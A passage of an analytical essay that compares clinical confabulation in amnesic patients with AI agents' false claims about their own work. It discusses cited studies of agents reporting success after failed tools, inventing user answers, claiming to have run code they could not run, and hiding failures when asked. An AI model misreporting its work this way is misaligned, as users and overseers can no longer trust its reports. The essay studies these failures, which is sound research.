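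All five spontaneous confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The other amnesic patients did about as well as the healthy group. The sixth spontaneous confabulator, Patient 4, was not available, but she had failed a similar test. She could recognise words from two lists learned an hour apart but could not tell which words she had learned first.

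Five patients is a small sample, but a complete separation between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also fits the patients' behaviour, since Patient 1 seemed to treat a time when her children were small as the present. Schnider later developed it into the theory that such patients fail to suppress memories irrelevant to the present. However, the score did not predict intrusions, so what the test measures probably does not explain provoked confabulation.

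Patients who made more intrusions also tended to recall more correct words after a delay and to produce more words in a fluency test, in which people name as many words as they can under a simple rule. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search their damaged memories more widely, and so retrieve more wrong words as well as more right ones. They had noticed that some patients made intrusions only in their earliest memory tests, while others began after several months. This suggests that intrusions reflect a strategy patients can take up or drop more than a fixed symptom.

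### Explanations that patients invent under questioning

A question can also provoke a confabulation by exposing an earlier one. Moscovitch calls the original false account a primary confabulation, and the ones a patient produces to reconcile it with other facts secondary confabulations. HW's primary confabulation was that he had been married for four months. His claim to have adopted his four grown children was secondary, and he produced more when questioned further. When Moscovitch asked whether he had really first married at 61, HW said this was his second marriage and he had divorced his first wife. He also said he was Catholic, and when Moscovitch suggested that this would make a divorce difficult, HW replied that the first marriage was invalid.

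Moscovitch thinks that a wish to cover a lapse might explain these repairs, but not the claim that made them necessary. HW had no apparent reason to understate the length of his marriage by thirty years, and he seems to have been answering an ordinary question honestly.

Confronting a patient doesn't always produce a new story. Moscovitch found that some patients dropped a false account at once in deference to the examiner, while others kept to it. Either way, they usually showed little concern, and they became determined only when they were acting on a confabulation. A patient of Schnider's in Bern believed he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

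A patient's explanation of an error is poor evidence about its cause, since it may be a secondary confabulation, produced only because someone asked. A user who asks an agent why it reported success has a similar problem. The agent in Transluce's interview case admitted to inventing the user's answers, but we know this admission was true only because the transcript shows empty tool results. An agent might also confess because the question sounded like an accusation, or offer a plausible excuse unrelated to what went wrong.

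### Four forms of confabulation

Counting the wrong words a patient recalls from a list is a narrow measure of provoked confabulation. Patient 9 in the Bern study described unrealistic activities when asked about her plans for the day, and made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She said such things only in answer to questions and never acted on them, so the researchers did not class her as a spontaneous confabulator. But her answers are much closer to what clinicians since Bonhoeffer have meant by momentary confabulation than to recalling a wrong word.

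*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) measured provoked and spontaneous confabulation separately in 29 amnesic patients. It tested for four forms of confabulation, which a patient could have in any combination.

| Form | How the researchers identified it | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | False words when recalling a list | None of the other measures |
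| Momentary | False answers to a questionnaire about the patient's life, surroundings and general knowledge | Slow switching between tasks, answering fake questions, disorientation |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | False accounts that the patient acted on, together with disorientation | Confusing old pictures with current ones, failing to give up a disproved expectation |
| Fantastic | Nonsensical, implausible stories | Severe problems with memory and many other abilities (one patient only) |

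The one fantastic confabulator was a 34-year-old man whose brain had lacked oxygen after a cardiac arrest. He said that a helicopter had landed in his garden and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him because he was a spy. He gave 21 false answers to the questionnaire, more than any other patient, but made only one intrusion. Across all the patients, the number of intrusions did not predict the number of false answers. Nahum and colleagues concluded that the term "provoked confabulation" is of little use for explaining causes unless researchers specify whether they mean intrusions or false answers.

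Ten patients had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and one believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, even though they visited him regularly. On a version of the repeated-pictures test, these ten averaged 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the others.

The behaviourally spontaneous confabulators also did badly on a new test in which two faces appeared on a screen and the patient had to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk usually stayed with the same face for several turns and then failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. After such a turn, they chose the old face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. The researchers compare this to a patient's continued belief in a plan or idea that events never confirm.

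The later study did not reproduce the 1996 finding that patients who made more intrusions had better recall and fluency, so the idea that intrusions come from a wider search now has weaker support. Patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers to the questionnaire, although fake questions had not distinguished confabulators in Bern. Gap-filling may therefore contribute to false answers in conversation, even if it has little to do with intrusions or with acting on false beliefs.

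### Objections to a sharp division

The strongest evidence for a division separates false words in a list from false beliefs that patients act on. Much less evidence separates those beliefs from false answers in conversation. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, patients who acted on their confabulations also gave about twice as many false answers to the questionnaire as the others. When the researchers left out questions about time and place, which disoriented patients get wrong anyway, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A few patients had mainly one problem or the other. One gave seven false answers without acting on any, and another gave only one false answer but acted on a false belief. The researchers treat behaviourally spontaneous confabulation as a special case of momentary confabulation.

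Acting on a belief is also an imperfect sign that a confabulation was spontaneous. A patient might invent a business meeting in answer to a question and then set off to attend it. Another might be just as sure of a false belief but have no chance to act on it. Patient 9 was paralysed on her left side, which must have limited her ability to act on her imaginary plans. Nahum and colleagues accept that some patients with the same underlying failure may never act on their confabulations, or may do so too rarely for anyone to notice.

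Dalla Barba and Kopelman ask whether the forms of confabulation might lie on a single continuum. They point out that researchers have proposed two, three or four types, and that studies seldom report how much each patient confabulates. Researchers may therefore compare someone who has confabulated once or twice with someone who does it about almost everything. Dalla Barba and Kopelman liken this to studying the loss of words by comparing people who have forgotten one or two with people whose speech is severely impaired. The Bern study shares this weakness because it recorded only whether a patient had ever acted on a confabulation.

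Schnider was an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Another research team has found the repeated-pictures test less reliable in patients whose amnesia varied more in severity. A wrong word in a memory test and a false belief that sends a patient to the airport probably have different causes. False answers in conversation probably have several causes, and one of them may be the same failure that leads other patients to act on false beliefs.

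### Three kinds of false claim by an agent

An agent starts work only after a person or another program gives it a task, so no agent confabulates spontaneously if "spontaneous" means that nothing outside prompted the error. Schnider and colleagues could not rule out prompts for their patients either, so they looked at what the patients did. We can likewise examine how an agent's false claim arises and what the agent then does with it.

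Suppose a user asks an agent to move customer records into a new database, and the agent never makes a backup. It might make a false claim about this in any of three ways:

- The user asks whether there is a backup, and the agent says yes.
- Nobody asks, but the agent mentions a backup in its final report.
- Halfway through the task, the agent writes that it has made a backup, and then deletes the original records.

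Of the models' false reports, a false answer to a direct question most closely resembles provoked confabulation. AppWorld's agents recorded success or failure in a field that is much like a yes-or-no question. In some of Guo and colleagues' tasks, requiring an answer in a fixed format seems to have helped produce a false one, as pressing a patient to recall more words may do. But an agent that writes "success" could have written "fail", so the form of the question cannot fully explain the false answer.

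Volunteered claims are harder to classify as provoked or spontaneous. When an agent tells a customer who asked for a refund that the money is on its way, the customer expected to hear what happened but had not asked a specific question. On OverclaimBench, the agents had to explain how they scoped their reviews, so a claim to have read every file was partly an answer to a request. An agent writing any final report is answering an implied question about whether the work is finished. A false claim in a report is therefore more like a momentary confabulation than anything Patient 1 did, unless the agent also relied on the claim while working.

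Some agents rely on their own false claims. In Guo and colleagues' download tasks, agents that passed off their own document as the download could then use it for the rest of the job. The agent in Transluce's interview case saved its invented choices for other agents to follow. These cases look most like spontaneous confabulation in the strict sense. They can also do more damage than a false sentence in a report, because work that builds on the false claim may be wrong even if every later step is done competently.

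However, acting on a false claim is weaker evidence of belief in an agent than in a patient. Patient 1 would have had little reason to pack her suitcase unless she thought a child needed her. An agent may continue with a document it invented because its instructions call for another step and the document, now in its context, affects what it writes next. An agent deliberately deceiving the user would also have reason to keep its later steps consistent with the lie.

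It would be more informative if an agent falsely claimed to have made a backup and then deleted the original records. An agent that was trying to do the job well, and still had accurate information that no backup existed, would have a strong reason not to delete them. To learn from an agent's actions whether it treats a claim as true, we would need to see actions that make sense only if the claim is true.

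An agent's response to contrary evidence also matters. The patients who kept choosing the wrong face did not learn from the missing disk, whereas an agent that tries to open a nonexistent backup will get an error message and may correct itself. Yet the agent in the interview case kept inventing choices through sixteen empty answers. That resembles the patients' failure to learn, but it is a single case, and the agent may have been trying to finish the interview regardless of the answers.

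We don't know how common each kind of false claim is. Smyth and colleagues, Advani, and Guo and colleagues counted false reports without sorting them this way, so their rates may combine errors with different causes.

### A clinical typology tested on trivia

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies Kopelman's distinction directly to a language model. It turns three features from his 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease into measurements. The paper uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next pieces of text, as a proxy for how confidently the model delivers an answer. Entropy is low when a few continuations are much more probable than the rest. An elaboration ratio is the proxy for how much of a story the model builds around its answer, and the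 gap between the model's stated and actual confidence is the proxy for failed self-monitoring.

The researchers applied these measures to 200 outputs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The model answered trivia questions with written reasoning turned on or off. The researchers used the measures to sort the outputs into six categories and compared the results with their own hand labels for 50 examples.

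Agreement with the hand labels was κ = 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two sets of labels agree 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time. That is good agreement, but it shows only that the measurements reproduce the researchers' own labels, not that the categories correspond to two disorders or even to two different processes in the model.

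With reasoning turned off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated 66% of the time. The paper classed 29% of the outputs as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. Reasoning increased both correct and false answers, a little like the Bern patients who recalled more right words along with more wrong ones. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss the large increase in confident errors.

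But all these outputs were answers to questions, so by the clinical definition they were provoked. In the paper, "spontaneous" means confident, elaborate and coherent. Schnider and colleagues rejected this kind of definition in 1996 because confabulations with such qualities are not necessarily unprompted. The model also could not act on a false answer, because it had no tools.

A model that gets a trivia question wrong may never have learned the answer, or may be unable to retrieve it. An agent that falsely reports that tests passed, by contrast, usually has the record of what happened in its context. Larger models know far more trivia than this one did, but they could not use that knowledge to determine whether a particular test had run an hour ago. Trivia questions are also a poor way to detect spontaneous confabulation in patients. Schnider notes that patients who confabulate spontaneously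 typically keep their general knowledge, and that their false stories concern what they have just been doing and are about to do.

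## Filling gaps in memory

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients make up memories to replace ones they lack. Bonhoeffer's phrase "confabulation of embarrassment" adds a motive by implying that the patient notices the lapse and wants to hide it. DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual, left out the motive. As Schnider and colleagues quote it, confabulation is the recitation of imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory". In every version of the theory, the patient invents an answer in place of a missing memory, but the versions differ on why the patient answers at all.

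Embarrassment as a motive fits poorly with the modern definition of confabulation, which excludes any intent to deceive. A patient who knows he has forgotten something and covers it up is close to lying. In 1932, the psychiatrist van der Horst left open whether the patient's defence against embarrassment was conscious. The psychiatrist Arnold Pick had already proposed an explanation that involved no motive. According to Nahum and colleagues, in 1921 he compared confabulation to the way the visual system fills in the blind spot, a small area of each eye that cannot detect light. On Pick's view, a patient may be as unaware of the gaps in his memory as we are of the blind spot. Bortolotti similarly describes HW, the man who said he had adopted his four children, as filling the gaps with guesses that are plausible given what he still knows, and believing them.

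### Questions that nobody can answer

If missing memories cause confabulation, patients should confabulate wherever their memory fails, including on questions that healthy people would answer with "I don't know".

Mercer and colleagues tested something close to this in 1977. According to Schnider and colleagues, the researchers asked patients very difficult questions. In a second session, the examiner returned to the questions each patient had been unable to answer and claimed to have forgotten to write down the patient's answers. This gave patients inclined to cover gaps a good reason to say something, but the patients who confabulated more did not answer more of these questions.

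However, the design made a negative result more likely. If a patient invented an answer in the first session, Mercer and colleagues did not repeat the question in the second, so they tested only gaps that the patient had already admitted to.

Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery avoids this problem. It has 165 questions, 15 in each of eleven categories, and in two categories the right answer is "I don't know". One covers general knowledge ("What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?") and the other covers the patient's own past ("Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?"). In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) gave the battery twice, about a year apart, to 13 patients with severe confabulation. The patients did well on the unanswerable questions, and only questions about basic personal facts, such as their age and number of children, produced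 as many correct answers. They confabulated most when asked about events in their own lives.

Dalla Barba and La Corte seem to go too far in treating earlier results of this kind as disconfirming the theory. In the 2016 study, healthy people gave significantly more correct answers than the patients in every category, including the two where "I don't know" was correct. So the patients filled some gaps that healthy people left open. They also confabulated more often on the unanswerable questions than on questions about the current time and place. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which was lenient about time. The researchers counted a wrong answer about the current year as a confabulation only if it was more than five years out, and no similar margin is possible for an invented occupation for Monroe's father.

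Some patients readily fill such gaps. C, the man who thought he had been in hospital for two days, had a raised confabulation score on the unanswerable questions about his own past. Kopelman notes that an earlier patient, AB, showed a similar pattern.

The best evidence for gap-filling comes from the later study of four forms of confabulation, but it depends heavily on one patient's scores. Nahum and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.69 between the number of fake questions that patients answered and the number of false answers they gave on the questionnaire. Only 15 patients had scores on both tests, and 11 of them answered no fake questions at all. The man who told the story about soldiers and a helicopter scored highest on both. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.30, which is not statistically significant in a group of 14. The questionnaire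 also included some "I don't know" questions, but patients confabulated answers to these so rarely that the researchers did not analyse them separately.

The negative evidence is just as limited, since only five spontaneous confabulators took the fake-question test in Bern. Still, the experiments count against the idea that confabulating patients fill every kind of gap.

Unanswerable questions make it certain that there is a gap in the patient's knowledge, but they also remove most of the embarrassment, so the results are weaker evidence against embarrassment as a motive for confabulation. People are rarely embarrassed that they have forgotten what they did on a particular day in 1985, or that they don't know where a nonexistent town is. It is embarrassing not to know whether you have had breakfast or why you are in hospital, and patients often answer such questions falsely. But false answers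 to everyday questions are hard to interpret. A patient who says he had breakfast at home may be covering a lapse or remembering another breakfast.

Some evidence supports the second possibility, that the patient has the wrong memory rather than no memory. In the 2016 study, habits that the patient mistook for particular events made up 37% of confabulations in the first session and 36% in the second. When asked what they did yesterday, patients often say they went to work or had dinner at home as usual. Dalla Barba and La Corte think the routine replaces an event the patient can't retrieve. On this account, the patient still has a gap but needs no motive to fill it and doesn't invent anything. This account also has trouble explaining the responses to the question about 1985, because "I went to work" would be a natural answer there too, and most patients didn't give an answer like that.

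Reviewers still accept part of the theory. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) writes that a wish to fill gaps or avoid embarrassment probably explains some momentary confabulations. He finds no link between that wish and the confabulations that patients act on, but says the wish might influence what those patients say, and perhaps how readily they talk about it, even if a different failure makes them believe it.

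### Pleasant and unpleasant confabulations

A patient may also have a motive for preferring one false account to another. The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues have argued that confabulations are often wishful, making the patient's situation seem better than it is. Their studies found a bias towards pleasant content. For example, a patient may believe that he is well and is in hospital only to accompany a sick friend.

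This theory explains the content of a confabulation more than its cause. Many people wish they were not ill, but very few come to believe that they are visiting a friend. A wish can decide which false account a patient gives only after something has gone wrong with his memory or with how he checks it.

A bias towards pleasant content does not prove that wishes cause confabulation. Most patients had a job, a home and better health before their brain injury, so if they mistake old habits for current events, their false accounts will usually be more pleasant than the truth. To tell whether wishes or old habits explain the bias, researchers would need to compare a patient's confabulations with his ordinary life before the injury, and not only with his life in hospital.

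Some confabulations are unpleasant. One patient of Nahum and colleagues believed that his wife and daughter had just died. Schnider describes a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. In the Bern study, the man who wanted to arrange a deer hunt also went to a doctor, very worried that he might not get leave from military duties the next day. A wish to improve one's situation can't easily explain these beliefs, although the lawyer's and the soldier's could be old routines. Dalla Barba and La Corte reasonably hold that motivation shapes some confabulations but not others.

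### When an agent lacks the information

An AI agent can have a real gap too. A web page may fail to load, or a file the user mentioned may not be attached. The agent then has to reply without the information the user wanted.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolated this moment with 100 tasks, each consisting of a user's request and the record of a tool that had already failed. The tested model only had to write the reply. It did not choose the tool and could not try again. The tasks covered five kinds of failure: an unavailable web page or other source, a missing attachment, code that would not run, denied access, and out-of-date data.

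Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The first asked for an accurate and helpful response. The second added a rule against claiming to have seen, checked or finished anything without evidence, and asked the model to disclose the problem. The third, which Zhu and colleagues call an evidence contract, required the model to fill in four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human raters marked a reply as containing a fabricated detail if it gave something concrete, such as a number or quotation, that the model could have known only if the tool had worked. They marked it as a false success if it claimed the failed step or task had succeeded.

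| Instructions | Fabricated detail | False success | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 28.3% | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Rule against unsupported claims | 14.3% | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Four labelled fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Each row covers 1,200 replies to the same 100 tasks, so the number with fabricated details fell from about 340 to about 170 and then to about 10. The share of useful replies rose, so the models did not achieve this by refusing to help. They could still, for instance, suggest uploading the file again.

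The missing information was the same in every row, so a gap alone does not make these models invent something. The models could also usually detect the gap, since they reported it when the instructions gave them a place to do so. Pick's comparison with the blind spot therefore fits poorly here. The embarrassment theory fits better in one respect, because it holds that the patient senses the gap and responds to pressure to hide it.

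The effect of pressure was large, at least in the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested. One-fifth of the tasks required a choice between fixed options, and on these the three models falsely reported success in 85% of replies under the basic instructions. The rate was close to zero when the user was neutral, in a hurry or expecting a particular answer. Nearly all the remaining false successes must have come from tasks in which the user asked the model to conceal the failure. A model that does so is following an instruction, which has little to do with confabulation.

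These comparisons have limits. The forced-choice tasks differed from the neutral ones, so their content may explain some of the difference. The instructions that added the four fields also changed other wording, so Zhu and colleagues can't say which part helped. They also included no tasks in which the tool had worked, so they might have missed an instruction that made models too cautious. Capability does not seem to be the main problem. Under the basic instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported success in 34% of its replies, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did so in 6%.

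An agent may also lack information about its own past. In April 2025 Transluce studied a prerelease version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on its own laptop. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number and said it had tested whether the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model said it had made a mistake in copying the number.

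Transluce suggested several causes, one of which closely resembles amnesia. OpenAI's software removed the model's written reasoning from the context after each reply, so if the user then asked how the model had found an answer, it had no record of what it had done. Instead of saying that it didn't know, it gave an account that would have been plausible from a human programmer. C was in much the same position when the interviewer asked how long he had been in hospital, and his answers about things he could no longer remember were also plausible.

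This explanation works only for the later questions. When the model first claimed to have run code, its context still contained its reasoning for that reply and its instructions, which gave it no means of running anything. The lost reasoning may explain why the model defended the claim with a story about copying, but not why it made the claim.

### Why a model might learn to guess

The way researchers score language models may encourage them to guess, much as embarrassment might encourage a person to, though embarrassment is an implausible motive for a model. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance even when *p* is one in a hundred.

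Kalai and colleagues set out this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They trace the original errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but developers want high scores on the standard tests, most of which give no credit for that answer.

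OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess earns on average

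*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. They would also state the penalty in the question, so that the model knows how sure it has to be.

This account gives a plausible cause for gap-filling in models that doesn't require feelings. It also fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose models did badly when they had to choose from fixed options and well when they had a field for limitations. A model that has learned to treat every question as an exam might behave this way. But the experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so its results only weakly support the account. The account also assumes that the model is uncertain, but an agent that misreports its own work often has no reason to be uncertain.

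### When the record is still there

Gap-filling can explain a false report only if the agent lacks some information when it writes the report. The coding agent that writes "all tests pass" after the test command has failed claims both that the tests ran and that they passed. The error message is still in the agent's context and shows whether the tests ran, so the agent has no gap to fill on the point it gets wrong.

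The agent does have a gap in its knowledge about whether its repair works, because the tests did not run. "All tests pass" thus combines a guess about the program with a false statement about what the agent did. Gap-filling, or a habit of guessing, can explain why the agent says that the program works, but not why it says that it ran the tests. It could have made the same guess honestly by writing that the repair should work but that the tests did not run.

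The same distinction applies to OverclaimBench, whose files all fitted into each model's context. An agent that describes a file it never opened is filling a gap, because it doesn't have the contents. If it says it opened the file, it contradicts a record that it does have. Both kinds of error occur in the tasks of Zhu and colleagues. A model that summarizes a missing attachment is filling a gap, but if it claims to have read the attachment, it contradicts the failure notice it has just received.

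A model does not always use the information in its context. When it writes its report, it may give too little weight to an error message thousands of lines back, which in practice would be a kind of gap. Patients can have the same trouble. Some of those in Bern recognised pictures normally but could recall almost nothing from a list of words. If an agent has this kind of gap, the main thing to explain is why it did not use the record. Gap-filling would explain only what it said instead.

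A long context cannot explain all the cases either. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, most tasks had a single step, and the model saw little more than the request and the failed result. Three recent models still falsely reported success in 85% of the forced-choice replies. It is very unlikely that they lost track of the failure in such a short record.

Explaining a false report on a longer job starts with checking what was in the agent's context when it wrote the report. If the surrounding software had already deleted the error message, gap-filling is a reasonable explanation. The agent could no longer see the message, just as o3 could not see its discarded reasoning when users asked about it. Published rates of false reports seldom separate these cases from ones where the message was still in context, so we don't yet know what share involve a real gap.

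## Mistaking a planned or imagined act for a real one

Someone who meant to lock the front door may later remember thinking about it and conclude that they locked it. They have misjudged where a memory came from, which psychologists call a failure of source monitoring. This can happen without any gap in memory or intent to deceive. Some psychologists think confabulation is a severe form of this error. An AI agent might make the same mistake, since its context contains plans as well as results.

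### How people judge the source of a memory

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) described the framework that much later research uses, in which people have to infer where a memory came from because memories have no label that gives their source. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* gives the main clues as the sights, sounds, time and place, which are usually more detailed in memories of real events, and traces of the mental work that produced the memory, which are usually more common in memories of imagined events. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* groups memories of planning with memories of imagined events. For example, a memory of locking the door might include the click of the lock, while a memory of planning to lock it might include the reason for doing so.

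People also rely on what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This usually works, but it fails when something unusual happened. It can also produce an answer when the person has no memory of the occasion. For example, someone who locks the door every morning will tend to assume they locked it today.

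Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for judging whether the source of a memory was the outside world or one's own mind. *Monitoring what is real* reports that healthy people who hear some words and imagine others more often mistake an imagined word for a heard one than the reverse.

People make similar errors about their own actions. Imagining an action, or watching someone else perform it, can lead people to remember performing it themselves. *Observation inflation as source confusion* points out that these errors can matter when the action is taking medication.

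A false statement may have the same effect. *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* describes an experiment in which 30 participants performed some actions and only imagined others. They later falsely said that they had performed one of the imagined actions. Sixteen (53%) had correctly reported imagining that action in an earlier memory test, but reported performing it in a later one. Some of the 16 might have changed their answers even without making the false statement. False denials had almost no effect. After repeatedly denying an action they had performed, none of the participants came to believe that they had only imagined it.

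### Two explanations of what goes wrong in patients

If confabulation is a failure of reality monitoring, patients who confabulate should often mistake imagined events for real ones. In *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (2010), Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice tested this in three patients who confabulated after an aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery. The patients heard some words and imagined others, then had to say which were which. They tended to say they had heard words they had only imagined.

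Healthy people also tend to answer "heard", so the patients may have an exaggerated form of a normal error. But this tendency doesn't necessarily mean that the imagined words seemed real to the patients, who might prefer that answer when they can't tell and have to guess. Three patients are also too few to show how common the problem is among people who confabulate.

Schnider doubts that source monitoring explains the confabulations that patients act on. He reports that source-monitoring tests did not distinguish patients who confabulate from those who don't, either in his own unpublished data or in a 1997 study by Johnson, who had helped develop the framework.

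Schnider's own explanation is that reality filtering fails. This is his name for the process by which the orbitofrontal cortex suppresses memories irrelevant to the present. He thinks the filter acts before a person knows what the memory is. His team recorded the brain's electrical activity while healthy people took the repeated-pictures test. Pictures that were familiar from an earlier run but new in the current one produced a distinctive response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas signs of recognition appeared only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Source monitoring, by contrast, usually takes conscious effort and involves a different part of the frontal lobes.

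One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, was in his clinic after a burst aneurysm. She kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she worked there and had patients to see. Her memories of being a psychiatrist were real, but she treated that work as current. Reality filtering explains this kind of error better than a confusion between imagined and real events does.

But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a failed filter could also have damaged reality monitoring and so caused the errors that Turner and colleagues observed. Schnider suggests that the brain stores a thought again each time it comes to mind. If the filter has failed, the brain stores a passing thought as though it were part of reality, and the patient may later remember experiencing an event that he only talked about.

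An experiment could help decide between the two explanations by having patients hear some words and imagine others in each of two sessions, then asking which words they had heard in the second session. If reality monitoring has failed, patients should wrongly choose words they imagined in that session. If reality filtering has failed, they should be most likely to choose words they heard in the first. Since a failed filter could cause both errors, patients who make only one kind would be the most informative. If some patients confused imagined words with heard ones and acted on false beliefs, but could still tell which session each word came from, Schnider's explanation would be in doubt.

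Recovery could provide another test. Schnider's patients stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to do the repeated-pictures test. If they still confused imagined words with heard ones after they stopped confabulating, this confusion alone could not have caused their confabulations.

### What an agent's context can prove

Different kinds of text in an agent's context are evidence of different things. In the invented example of the coding agent, the programmer's request to keep the tests passing shows only what the programmer wanted, and the agent's message "Next I'll run the tests" shows only what it planned to do. An earlier message from the agent saying "all tests pass" shows only that it made the claim. The output of the test command is much better evidence of whether the tests passed. A summary of earlier work, or a report from a subagent, is only as reliable as the model that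 wrote it.

Unlike a human memory, most of this text has a label, added by the software, that shows whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. This should make source monitoring easier for an agent than for a person, if the model uses the labels. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a study of attacks on models, found that when a text's style conflicts with its label, the style affects the model's internal representation of the text more than the label does. The labels also can't distinguish a plan from a claim to have carried it out, because the model wrote both.

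Reality filtering also has a rough counterpart in agents. Suppose an agent changes a program after all the tests have passed, then reports that the tests pass. The earlier result was real, but it no longer applies. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some facts in agents' stored memories later reversed. Agents that kept the old entries alongside the new ones did worse than agents with no stored memory, while agents whose contradicted entries were removed stayed accurate. Out-of-date information can therefore mislead an agent, although the experiment measured general accuracy, not reports of finished work.

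### Whether models know what they wrote

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the human test for six models from the Gemma and Llama families. Each model was either given two words and copied the second, or given one word and generated a second to go with it. It then had to classify the second word as supplied or self-generated. When tested immediately, the models always identified their own words correctly. When tested after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback, they correctly classified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own.

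This looks like the tendency of Turner's patients, but most of the models could barely distinguish the two kinds of word and mostly favoured the answer "external". Only Llama 3.3 70B did much better. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs may have fallen outside the context in the longer runs.

The direction of the error would matter for an agent, because if it mistook its own earlier claim that the tests passed for a tool result, it would treat the claim as evidence. But the experiment used single words, not tool results, and it is unclear how far its findings apply to newer models.

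*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested more capable models on a related task. The researchers inserted text into a model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had written it. For example, the inserted text might argue for blockbuster games when the model consistently preferred indie ones. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of such insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own writing as inserted. With the most helpful instructions tested, it identified 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. But when models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that someone had altered it.

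The models seemed to work out authorship from clues, much as Johnson and colleagues think people do. Claude Opus 4.5's answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed hidden formatting tags that had accidentally got into one set of transcripts. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task in it had succeeded. An agent that judged its own past this way might be most likely to claim it had done a skipped step when the rest of the job seemed to have gone well.

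In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, examined what happens inside a model when it makes such a judgement. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say this, the models usually replied that the word was an accident. Lindsey then planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity as it read the sentence, before the forced answer. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the concept after the answer did not have a similar effect.

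The model therefore seems to consult a trace of what it had been about to say, as well as rereading its answer. This is a sensible way to detect inserted text, but it would be a risky way to check actions, because an agent that intended to run the tests and never did would still find a trace of that intention and could conclude that it had run them. Nobody has shown that agents check their actions this way. Lindsey asked whether a model had meant to say a word that was plainly in its answer, not whether an event had happened. Lindsey also stresses that this kind of introspection is highly unreliable in the models tested.

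A model can also recognise its own text without being asked. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models are less uncertain about what comes next when they wrote the text so far than when another model did. At least in Llama 3.1 70B, explicitly reporting inserted text depends on a separate mechanism, which compares the answer with a stored trace of the topic the model had planned. When the researchers changed this trace to match the inserted text, the model's probability of reporting the insertion fell below 1% for four of the five topics tested and to 16% for the fifth.

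Schnider makes a loosely similar distinction in people between a fast, automatic filter and slower, deliberate monitoring. But Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents carrying out tasks, whose contexts mix the model's own text with large amounts of tool output.

We also can't always tell from a model's words whether it has confused two sources. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model may write the same sentence whether it read the information in its context or recalled it from training. When a model restated the flawed proof in its standard form for Smyth and colleagues, they could see the substitution only because the file contained an error.

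### Which confusions produce false reports

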